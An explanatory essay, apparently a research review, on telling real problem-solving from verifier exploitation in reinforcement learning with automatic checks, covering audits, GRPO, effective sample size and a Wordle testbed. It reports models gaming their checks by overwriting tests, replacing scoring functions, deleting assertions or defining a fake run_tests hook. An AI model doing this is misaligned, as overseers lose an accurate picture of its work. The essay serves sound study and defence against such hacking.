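# How to tell whether an AI policy has solved new problems or is exploiting its verifier

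## Why the same score can mean two different things

Developers increasingly use automatic checks both to train AI systems and to grade them. The score may come from running the system's code against tests, comparing its final answer with an answer key, or having another model judge the output. Developers can run such checks millions of times, but people have confirmed their accuracy on only some kinds of output. As training proceeds, a system may start to score well with other kinds. The same high score could then mean either that the system has learned to solve problems it could not solve before or that it has learned to produce wrong outputs that the check accepts.

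### A coding task and its test suite

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) describes a solution that ChatGPT wrote for a problem in HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 programming problems. The task was to write a function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program found and sorted the shared elements, but its last line turned the sorted list into a set, a data structure that does not preserve order. The program still passed every HumanEval test because the elements in those tests happened to come out in order. The bug appeared only when Liu and colleagues added many more inputs, including two identical lists containing 6, 8 and 1.

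The system that writes the program is the *policy*, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever turns a situation into an action or an output. The test suite is the *verifier*, the automatic check that accepts, rejects or scores an output. Verifiers are also used outside programming. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 of them for robots and defines a verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. It also finds that a high score is less informative about the task when verdicts take fewer resources to produce, come earlier and are more frequent. The check that developers can run throughout training is therefore seldom the one they would trust most.

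A *correctness label* is a trusted judgement of whether an output achieves the intended task. It must come from a source other than the verifier, such as an expert who reads the program or a far larger set of tests. ChatGPT's program is an *accepted error*, an output that the verifier accepts although it fails the task. An *audit* compares the verifier's verdicts with correctness labels on a chosen set of outputs to measure how often the verifier is wrong. The *audited region* consists of the kinds of task and output on which an audit has measured that error rate.

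Suppose an auditor labels 500 accepted programs, all short and built from ordinary loops, and finds that 1% are wrong. That result gives an error rate for programs of that kind, but not for programs that rely on recursion or an unfamiliar library. The auditor decides how to group programs, and careless grouping can hide a problem because an incorrect program, such as one with a misplaced set, can look much like the correct programs in its group.

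Labels are also harder to get than the definition suggests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 873 bug fixes that had passed their tests from the training data of an open coding agent, and ran each one alongside the trusted fix for the same bug. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the trusted fix on a case described in the bug report. Language-model reviewers then judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes to be wrong and attributed most of the other differences to harmless variations, such as ordering or formatting. No human checked the 6.9% figure.

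### How training uses the verdicts

Most of the evidence on this problem concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced for training a language model on the verdicts of an automatic check. The model answers a problem, a program accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes accepted answers more likely. A common algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy samples a group of answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r* of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer by comparing it with its group:

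*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 of the 16 pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all 16 pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

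The formula doesn't include correctness, so if one of the four passing answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the three correct ones. Sometimes all the passing answers are wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models on Python exercises with about three tests each, then rescored their programs with about a hundred extra tests per exercise. In 12% to 14% of the groups that contained an accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so the update reinforced only programs that failed them. Not all of these programs were wrong, because the extra tests have defects too. Zhang's closer inspection found that, depending on the model, between 45% and 63% of the accepted programs that failed the extra tests were truly wrong.

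Training also makes the policy's outputs less like those an auditor has examined. The policy trains on its own outputs, so each update changes the outputs that can be rewarded in the next. Developers often want training to produce new behavior. DeepSeek, for example, skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer, with much more self-checking and many more alternative attempts. An audit of the early answers would have covered little that resembled the late ones.

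If anything keeps a policy near its starting point, it is a penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek set that penalty low and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference moved with the policy. Zhang used no penalty. Audits mostly don't follow the policy as it changes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and observed that almost all the error rates they collected come from fixed sets of outputs.

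### Generalisation, exploitation and mixtures of the two

A policy that scores well with outputs outside the audited region has achieved *genuine generalisation* if trusted labels would confirm its success across the new class of problems. It has engaged in *verifier exploitation* if its score has risen because optimisation has made errors that the verifier accepts more frequent. Exploitation does not require intent. A policy that makes the same accepted errors at the same rate as before training is not exploiting the verifier, because those errors have not raised its score since training began.

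In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced a clear case of exploitation. They used GRPO to train a small language model to replace a string of digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers planted the hint and had already shown the model examples of copying it, so the result shows how much a score can overstate correctness but provides little evidence of how often that happens elsewhere.

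Mixtures of the two are harder to interpret. Let *p* be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and *q* the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted outputs that are incorrect. The share of outputs that are both accepted and correct is then *p*(1 − *q*). Training pushes *p* up, but *q* can rise or fall. Suppose *p* rises from 50% to 80% while *q* rises from 2% to 30%. The share of outputs that are both accepted and correct rises from 49% to 56%, so the policy is solving more problems and also exploiting the verifier more. If *q* had risen to 50% instead, that share would have fallen to 40% despite the same increase in the score.

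*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mixture. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using a weak model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models graded the same answers, but their grades didn't influence the training. The weak grader's scores rose sharply, while the stronger graders' scores rose much less and then levelled off. On the medical questions, the stronger graders unanimously rejected 39% (by weight) of the criteria the weak grader newly credited at the start of training, and 65% by the end.

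### Three sources of false success

Accepted errors arise in different ways, and the difference decides what will expose them.

A verifier may apply a sound criterion incorrectly. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics checker that is meant to test whether an answer equals the reference answer, but accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. Models acting as judges make the same kind of error when they credit an answer that meets only one part of a two-part requirement, which was the most frequent failure in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

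The criterion can also omit something that matters, and then even a faultless check accepts bad outputs. HumanEval's tests correctly established that ChatGPT's function gave the right result on the listed inputs, but the list was too short. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) relays a report that the record-deletion check in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks for software agents, would accept a run that also deleted unrelated records. The same problem can arise in formal mathematics. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

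A policy may also interfere with the scoring itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analysed this possibility before language models made it common. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models now do this in coding tasks by overwriting unit tests, replacing scoring functions, deleting assertions or ending the program before the tests can fail. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi tabulate, a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended with a hack rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of the problems.

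A more accurate verifier corrects misjudgement but doesn't help with omission. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong grader, judges who used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers without the list preferred the model from before training. Putting the scoring code out of the policy's reach stops interference but not misjudgement or omission. Some cases are hard to classify. One of the fixes that Rajan found in real training data skipped exactly the item that the test examined. It didn't touch the scoring code, so it counts as an omission in the tests, but few programmers would call it an honest mistake.

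### What the score leaves open: a running example

Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 programs from a policy. Of these, 600 are of a kind that an audit has covered, with 1% of accepted programs wrong. The remaining 400 are of a kind that nobody has audited. Let *e* stand for the unknown fraction of wrong programs among those 400. Then:

correct share = 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × (1 − *e*) = 0.594 + 0.40 × (1 − *e*)

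The correct share is 99.4% if every unaudited program is right (*e* = 0) and 59.4% if every one is wrong (*e* = 1). The policy's score is the same for every value of *e*.

The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the accepted programs are unaudited. More work on the audited kind would barely help, because even proof that all 600 of those programs were correct would only move the range to between 60% and 100%. The range can become this wide without anyone making a mistake. Earlier in training, when perhaps 5% of accepted programs were unaudited, the same audit would have placed the correct share between 94.05% and 99.05%. The verifier is the same as it was then, so the wider range comes from changes in the policy.

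The audited 1% error rate implies that 99% of all 1,000 programs are correct only if the verifier is as reliable on the new kind of program as on the old, which is the question at issue. Even the bounds assume that 1% is still right for the audited kind, although the policy may now be writing those programs differently too. Trusted labels on a sample of the 400 would narrow the range.

### What "solved" can mean

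Evaluators who agree on every fact about a policy may still disagree about whether it has solved the new problems, because they apply different standards.

A policy can be right on the instances tried without being right across the whole class of problems. Genuine generalisation means meeting the stricter standard of being right across the whole class, which covers any two lists in the list exercise and, for a new kind of exercise, problems that nobody has yet posed. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes an experiment in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After RLVR, they often just listed the label of each example. The verifier accepted these answers because every label was right, but they contained no rule that could be applied to a new example.

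Some evaluators also require the policy to reach the right answer by a method that explains its success. Gupta and Joshi note that the designer has to make this choice before measuring anything, because a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is wrongly accepted if the designer wants valid reasoning, but is a success if the designer wants only the answer. The requirement may be excessive for a short program that works on every input, but it matters more when the user also needs the explanation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment on explanations of rule-based decisions, in which a verifier that checked only the outcome did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones.

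### Six approaches and three disputes

Evaluators have tried six ways of separating generalisation from exploitation:

- They can treat departure from the audited region as a warning in itself and withhold trust in the score until someone has investigated.
- They can collect trusted labels on the outputs that the policy produces now.
- They can score those outputs again with verifiers that played no part in training, preferably stronger ones.
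- They can change the task in ways that should not trouble a real solution and see whether the success survives.
- They can monitor the policy's reasoning, internal activity or logs for signs of exploitation.
- They can search the verifier itself for flaws, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes to do before training begins.

Supporters of these approaches disagree on three questions. The most basic is whether anything short of new correctness labels can distinguish solving new problems from exploiting the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot do so in general, but their proof leaves open how much other evidence can help.

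Researchers also disagree about whether an audit stays valid as the policy improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) argue in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that even an audit on fresh outputs can mislead, because a better policy may stop making the mistakes an auditor would use to test the verifier.

Researchers still disagree about whether policies discover verifier flaws during training or repeat errors they made before it. Zhang's results favour repetition, at least for small models and short runs. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) find that training can either suppress or amplify an error that the verifier accepts, depending largely on how many problems share it.

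## Treating departure from the audited region as a warning

An evaluator can begin without any new labels, by measuring how far the policy's outputs have moved from those that people have audited.

Developers adopt a verifier, such as a test suite or a grader, because its verdicts matched the goal on outputs they had seen or had in mind. That match is evidence only about those outputs, so there is reason to distrust success far from the audited outputs. Training makes the verdicts on new outputs even less trustworthy than ordinary extrapolation, because it selects outputs for their score. Suppose a policy tries 100 unfamiliar approaches to a task it cannot solve. None works, but the verifier wrongly accepts one. The verifier was right about 99 of the 100 approaches, but training reinforces only the one it accepted. After enough training, nearly every output the verifier accepts on that task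 is wrong.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulation in which a policy steers a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's commute, but the policy is trained to maximise average speed, which is a *proxy*, or imperfect stand-in, for that goal. The proxy works in ordinary traffic, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic run freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Its true reward fell to about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for human-like driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so records of ordinary traffic could not have exposed the flaw in the proxy, but the strange behaviour would have given anyone who noticed it a reason to investigate.

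### Correlated proxies and the divergence penalty

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) turns this observation into a definition of reward hacking that depends on a reference policy. The reference policy is the behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the proxy, or that supplied the data for learning it. A policy takes actions in states. For a language model that answers in one go, the state is the question and the action is the answer.

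A score counts as a proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than verifier exploitation. If a policy solves more problems than before and its hacked share also rises, it is exploiting its verifier but not reward hacking in this sense.

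The definition leads to a guarantee for policies that visit only states and actions the reference policy also visits:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence *χ*² measures how far the two policies differ, and is zero when they are identical. To compute it, one takes the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's visits for each state and action, averages that ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracts one. With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.5 when the divergence is 1. When the divergence is 4, the bound drops to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement.

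Developers can therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The usual penalty in language-model training, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state and grows only with the logarithm of their ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the ratio itself, and they count the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. The difference matters in their simulation of insulin treatment, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its individual actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

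In all five of their environments, training without a penalty ended with a lower true reward than the reference policy, and training with a well-tuned chi-squared penalty ended with a higher one. In the traffic simulation, the penalised policy reached −1,150, not far from the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward. These results use the best penalty strength for each environment, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that developers cannot tune against a true reward they do not know. They instead train the policy against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. The correlation does not limit the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad.

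### Measuring departure from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* can measure how far a policy has moved from the audited region. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as using records of another policy's behaviour to estimate how well a new policy would do, without running the new one. An audit is such a record because it consists of old outputs with trusted labels. Reweighting the audit towards the new policy shows how informative the old labels still are.

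Each recorded output *i* gets an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one:

*wᵢ* = *P*_new(output *i*) / *P*_old(output *i*)

The estimate is the weighted average of the recorded scores or labels. Its reliability depends on the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of records. Suppose instead that an audit has ten labelled outputs, nine with a weight of 0.1 and one with a weight of 9.1. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 82.9, so the ESS is 100/82.9, or about 1.2. The new policy's estimated success rate depends almost entirely on the heavy output, and changing that output's label from wrong to right would raise the estimate by 91 percentage points.

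The effective sample size (ESS) and the chi-squared penalty measure nearly the same thing. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives the ESS, as a fraction of the number of records, as 1/(1 + the variance of the weights) when the weights average one. In a large sample, that variance approaches the chi-squared divergence between the distributions that define the weights. For one-shot answers, a divergence of 4, where the guarantee above failed, means that the ESS is about a fifth of the number of records.

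For language models, the collapse happens quickly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that the weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), so small shifts multiply. If a new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight of the whole answer is about 17,000. Even a simple selection rule can leave little usable data in a record. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers a model that writes *N* answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and keeps the one with the highest reward. The ESS falls from 3,973 problems when *N* is 1 to about 25 when *N* is 256.

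Medical records show the same pattern. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a stroke-treatment policy had an effective sample size (ESS) of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, well below the 10% minimum that is a common rule of thumb. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) reports an ESS between 1 and about 2 out of 500 patients for several treatment policies. One of these chose treatments at random and another came from reinforcement learning, yet both had an ESS of 1.0. We can infer from these values that both policies differed from the doctors' practice, but not which policy was better.

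A high effective sample size (ESS) does not guarantee reliable estimates either. Landesberg and Narayan compared language-model policies on 4,961 user prompts. Even a near-copy of the model that had written the records reached an ESS of only 26%, because the recomputed probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the ESS above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance. Smoothing could not fix this because the records contained too few answers of the kind the new policies typically wrote.

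### The Wordle testbed

Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested directly whether such numbers can distinguish exploitation from improvement. The study was exploratory and used a single random seed. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, to play Wordle, in which a player has six guesses at a hidden word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. Roussel limited the guesses to 156 words, so every probability, and therefore every weight, could be computed exactly.

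The true score was higher for faster solutions, while the proxies rewarded coloured tiles. Roussel tested each proxy with Gate 1 and each trained policy with Gate 2. To pass Gate 1, a proxy had to give a competent reference policy at least 1.5 times the score of a random player and have a correlation of at least 0.30 with the true score. A proxy that rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones passed, with a ratio of 1.72 and a correlation of 0.67, but one that rewarded only yellow tiles failed. Gate 2 certified a trained policy as a hacker if, in direct play, its proxy score was higher and its true score lower than those of the common starting model. The two gates are close to a practical version of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

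Roussel first tried to make hacking emerge through GRPO, and failed seven times. Successive attempts increased the reward for yellow tiles, rewarded longer games by summing tile points over all turns, and finally removed the KL penalty. Several runs only made the policy play better. In the sixth, the policy began to prolong its games to collect tiles, but this behavior had disappeared by the end of training. At first, exploiting the proxy earned only 0.03 to 0.04 points more than playing well. In the last two attempts the advantage was about 1.2 points, but hacking still did not last.

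Roussel built the reward-hacking policies by distillation, training the model to imitate a scripted player that chased yellow tiles. The most destructive policy solved 12.5% of its games. A subtler one solved 64.5%, against 53.0% for the starting model, but took so many turns that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Judged by solve rate alone, it would have looked like an improvement. Another policy passed Gate 2 but then lost its certificate because its true score barely changed in two replications.

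The evaluation used 2,000 games recorded from the reference policy, which picked a random word 15% of the time so that no word had zero probability. Roussel set the threshold for the effective sample size (ESS) in advance at 5% of the recorded games.

| Policy | Result in direct play | ESS share | Floor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | About as good as the reference | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Sixth GRPO attempt | Not a hacker | 0.48 | 0.02 |
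| Degraded policy | Proxy and true score both down | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Best benign improver | Proxy and true score both up | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Former hacker, certificate withdrawn | Proxy up, true score unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Mild hacker | Proxy up, true score down | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Hacker that solves more games | Proxy up, true score down | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Destructive hacker | Proxy up, true score down | 0.00 | 0.15 |

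All three hackers in the evaluation had an ESS of 0.00, but the best benign improver, with 0.03, also fell below the threshold, even though its true score was about twice the reference policy's. The degraded policy passed, and the evaluation worked as intended for it, because the proxy score estimated from the records was 0.365, close to the actual 0.355 and correctly below the reference policy's.

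Roussel then asked whether any statistic could detect hacking rather than distance, and compared the subtle hacker with a benign policy whose weights had similar variance. Four of six diagnostics, including the ESS, tended to flag the hacker more than the benign policy. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to track the gap between proxy and true score clearly more closely than it tracked distance, and none did. The ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 against the required 0.50. The test was weak because Roussel had to estimate the hacker's gap with the same collapsed weights.

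The last column of the table is more promising. Because of the random picks, every word had a probability of at least about 0.1% in the recorded games. The "floor" measure is the fraction of a new policy's guesses that the reference policy would have made only at about that minimum rate. It was at most 0.05 for the benign policies and at least 0.15 for the hackers. The improver had moved far from the reference policy, but nearly all its guesses were still words that the reference policy would have chosen more often than the minimum rate.

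Roussel calls this a candidate pattern, not a detector. Nobody has built a hacker that uses only familiar words or a benign policy with unfamiliar preferences, either of which would break the pattern. All the hackers exploited the same proxy and learned from scripted players, and the benign policies mostly shared the reference policy's preferences. The former hacker is already a difficult case for the pattern because its floor share of 0.12 matched the degraded policy's, even though its true score had not changed.

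### Novelty and error

These results show the main weakness of the approach. A policy that solves problems its predecessor could not solve has to produce outputs that its predecessor rarely or never produced, so a large distance can indicate genuine generalisation as well as exploitation. Laidlaw and colleagues concede in an appendix that if a policy can improve only by doing something the reference policy never does, their bound cannot show the improvement, even when the true reward rises.

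Restricting the policy therefore also limits real improvement. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulation, training with the best chi-squared penalty achieved about a sixth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. Huang and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of their training because it limits what the model learns, and they cite several other teams that do the same. Developers who want a model to gain new abilities are unlikely to accept a rule that forbids new behaviour.

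Measuring distance from the audited region can also miss exploitation. A policy that occasionally makes an error the verifier accepts may raise its score by making that error more often, as Zhang's small models seem to have done. Its outputs then still resemble the audited ones.

Defenders of the approach can reply that an evaluator should use a warning to decide where new labels are needed, not to conclude that the policy is hacking. In the running example, the warning would pick out the 400 programs of an unaudited kind. Landesberg and Narayan use a measure of coverage in this way. They rely on old records only if at least 70% of the recorded answers are typical of the new policy, and otherwise collect fresh answers and have a small sample of them labelled. Roussel likewise suggests using the floor share to decide which policies to examine first, and leaves the verdict on hacking to direct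 evaluation. With this use, a false alarm leads to some unnecessary labelling but doesn't cause a real improvement to be rejected.

### When the departure is rare

Using distance this way assumes that an evaluator can find the departure. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove that finding it can take a very large amount of work. In their main example, the environment sends a policy down one of *M* branches at random, and every action earns the same reward. Each of the *M* possible policies behaves unusually on a different branch and normally on all the others. The auditor knows this setup and can inspect the policy's exact behaviour in any state, but has to find out which policy it is.

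An inspection reveals the unusual behaviour only if it checks the branch where that behaviour occurs, so after *n* inspections the auditor's chance of correctly identifying the policy is at most (*n* + 1)/*M*, where *M* is the number of branches. With 1,024 branches, a 90% chance takes 921 inspections. The number of inspections needed grows exponentially with the number of task features that define the branches. Ten yes-or-no features can define 1,024 branches, and an eleventh roughly doubles the number of inspections.

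An auditor who sees only sampled actions has a harder task. Just detecting that one of *M* possible triggers changes the policy's behaviour takes on the order of *M*/(*ρ*²*Δ*²) samples, where *ρΔ* is the size of the change in the simplest case. If there are 1,024 possible triggers and one shifts the probability of an action from 50% to 52%, this comes to about 2.6 million samples.

The result holds only when the unusual behaviour leaves no trace elsewhere. Shihab and colleagues give a counterexample, an eight-by-eight grid with 3,432 equally short routes from corner to corner. An auditor can identify the policy's route in 14 queries by following it, because each step rules out many alternatives. Errors the verifier accepts should be similarly easy to trace if they share a pattern, such as a way of formatting answers, but a deliberately planted backdoor may not be.

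Where the result does apply, an overall measure of distance gives little protection. If a policy departs from the reference on only one of 1,024 kinds of task, a random sample of 100 outputs has about a 9% chance of including that kind, so the measured distance will usually be close to zero.

Shihab and colleagues also prove that a penalty for departing from a trusted reference policy can remove the difficulty by leaving few high-scoring policies to tell apart. On a six-by-six grid, a moderate penalty cut 252 equally good routes to 16, and a stronger one left only the reference route. But their theorem assumes the reference policy is already optimal, and a developer with such a policy would have no new problems left for training to solve.

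## Checking the policy's new outputs with trusted labels

Distance from the audited region can show an evaluator where labels are missing. The direct way to get them is to sample the policy's current outputs and have a trusted reviewer label them. A trusted label settles whether an output is right, however strange it looks. The evaluator also doesn't need a theory of how the verifier might fail, because whether the verifier misjudges something or fails to check it, the result is an accepted output that the reviewer rejects.

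The sample has to be random. Reviewers who pick programs that look suspicious will overestimate the policy's error rate, and those who pick programs they can easily follow will probably underestimate it. If every accepted program of a given kind has the same chance of selection, the error rate among the sampled programs of that kind estimates the rate for all of them, and the evaluator can calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

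### What 300 labels can establish

In the running example, anywhere from 59.4% to 99.4% of the 1,000 accepted programs could be correct, because 400 of them are of a new kind that nobody has audited. Suppose the evaluator now labels a random 300 of those 400.

If all 300 are correct, the error rate for the new kind is probably very low, but it need not be zero. With an error rate of *e*, the chance that *n* labels turn up no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 300 labels and an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%. A rate above 1% would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, which makes 1% the 95% upper bound. (A handy approximation for the bound is 3/*n*.) The correct share of all accepted programs is then at least

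0.594 + 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.990

and the 40-point range has shrunk to less than half a point.

Suppose instead that 90 of the 300 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300), or 2.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way. The correct share is now

0.594 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.874

or about 87%, with a margin of 2 points. These margins apply to everything the policy would write of the new kind under the same conditions. For the 400 programs alone they are narrower, because only 100 remain unlabelled.

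In the second result, about 280 of the 400 new programs are right, so the policy is solving many problems of a kind nobody had checked it on. The other 120 or so are wrong programs that the verifier accepted. Whether they amount to exploitation depends on how common such errors were before training, so the evaluator also has to label a sample from the earlier policy.

An evaluator could also have spread the 300 labels evenly over all 1,000 accepted programs, in which case about 120 would fall on the new kind. If none of those 120 programs were wrong, the upper bound on the new kind's error rate would be 2.5% instead of 1%. At an error rate of 30%, the margin would be 8 points instead of 5. But the other 180 labels would test whether the old figure of 1% still holds, which the evaluator has to assume if all 300 labels go to the new kind.

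### Sampling unevenly and correcting for it

A compromise is to label a larger share of the new programs while still checking some familiar ones. Suppose the evaluator labels 240 of the 400 new programs and finds 72 errors, then labels 60 of the 600 familiar ones and finds one. The raw error rate is 73 out of 300, or 24%, which is far too high for the whole set because new programs are overrepresented in the sample.

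*Inverse-probability weighting*, which Horvitz and Thompson introduced in 1952, removes this distortion. Each labelled output counts as 1/*π* outputs, where *π* is the probability with which the evaluator selected it. A new program had a probability of 240/400 = 0.6 and a familiar one 60/600 = 0.1, so

estimated number wrong = 72/0.6 + 1/0.1 = 120 + 10 = 130

and the estimated correct share is again 87%.

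The evaluator can base the selection probabilities on anything known before labelling, including the distance measures that failed to separate hackers from improvers in Roussel's Wordle games. A poor measure wastes labels on uninteresting outputs but doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights correct for the unequal selection probabilities.

Small probabilities are risky, however, because each error found gets a large weight. The single error among the familiar programs counts as ten, so finding none or two would have moved the estimate by a percentage point. Heavy weights also made old records nearly useless for judging a new policy, but here the evaluator chooses the probabilities and can keep all of them well above zero. If the error rate is near 30% for the new kind and 1% for the old kind, putting about three-quarters of the labels on the new kind gives the most precise estimate.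 If the two rates are equal, the even spread is best. The evaluator doesn't know the new rate in advance, so it makes sense to label a small batch first to estimate it.

All these margins assume that the labels are independent, which fails when many outputs answer the same problem, because repeated attempts can have the same result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, reports on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Suppose the 300 labelled programs came from only 20 exercises, and all the programs for an exercise were right or wrong together. A sample with no errors would then be worth only 20 independent labels, and the upper bound on the error rate would be 14%. Testing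 whether a policy has mastered a class of problems therefore requires sampling problems as well as outputs.

### Spending labels during training

Developers can also use trusted labels during training to find wrong answers that the verifier accepted and lower their reward before updating the policy. But they usually can't check every accepted answer. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which answers to check and what reward to give the wrong ones.

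The main experiments used LeetCode programming problems and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The weak verifier, used for training, had a deliberate hole. A response could define its own function called run_tests, and the grader would run that function instead of the real tests. Each problem's real test suite served as the strong verifier and supplied the labels. Training started from a model that already exploited the hole, with 24% of its answers wrong but accepted by the weak verifier. At each of the 40 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems.

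The choice of answers follows from how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. If *k* of the *K* answers in a group pass and the rest all get the same lower reward, each passing answer has an advantage of

√[(*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*Kk*)]

In a group of 16 answers, a lone pass gets +3.75, while each of 15 passes gets only +0.25. Training therefore reinforces a lone pass very strongly even when it is an error, so a label that catches such an error helps most. Li and colleagues' low-pass budgeted audits sort the groups by number of passes and check whole groups, fewest passes first, until they have covered a fixed fraction of all the accepted answers. In the LeetCode runs, the fraction was a third.

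If an error caught by an audit gets the same reward as an ordinary failure, training may still favour the exploit on balance. In this environment, an accepted answer earns *a* = 3.5, and a rejected answer that compiles earns *b* = 0.5. In an unaudited group with four accepted errors and twelve failures that compile, the errors have an advantage of +1.68 and the failures −0.56. If an audit lowers the errors' reward to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group, while errors in unaudited groups still get positive advantages.

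Li and colleagues therefore give a caught error the *reflected penalty* 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. In the example, this is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. The errors now have an advantage of −1.68 and the failures +0.56, which are the unaudited values with their signs flipped. The group pushes the policy away from the exploit as strongly as it would have pushed towards it without the audit, which can offset the exploit's reinforcement in other groups.

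| Which accepted answers get a label | Reward for a caught error | Accepted errors among all answers, last ten steps | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| A third, in randomly ordered groups | −2.5 | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| A third, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
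| All | 0.5 | 3.1% | 5,161 |

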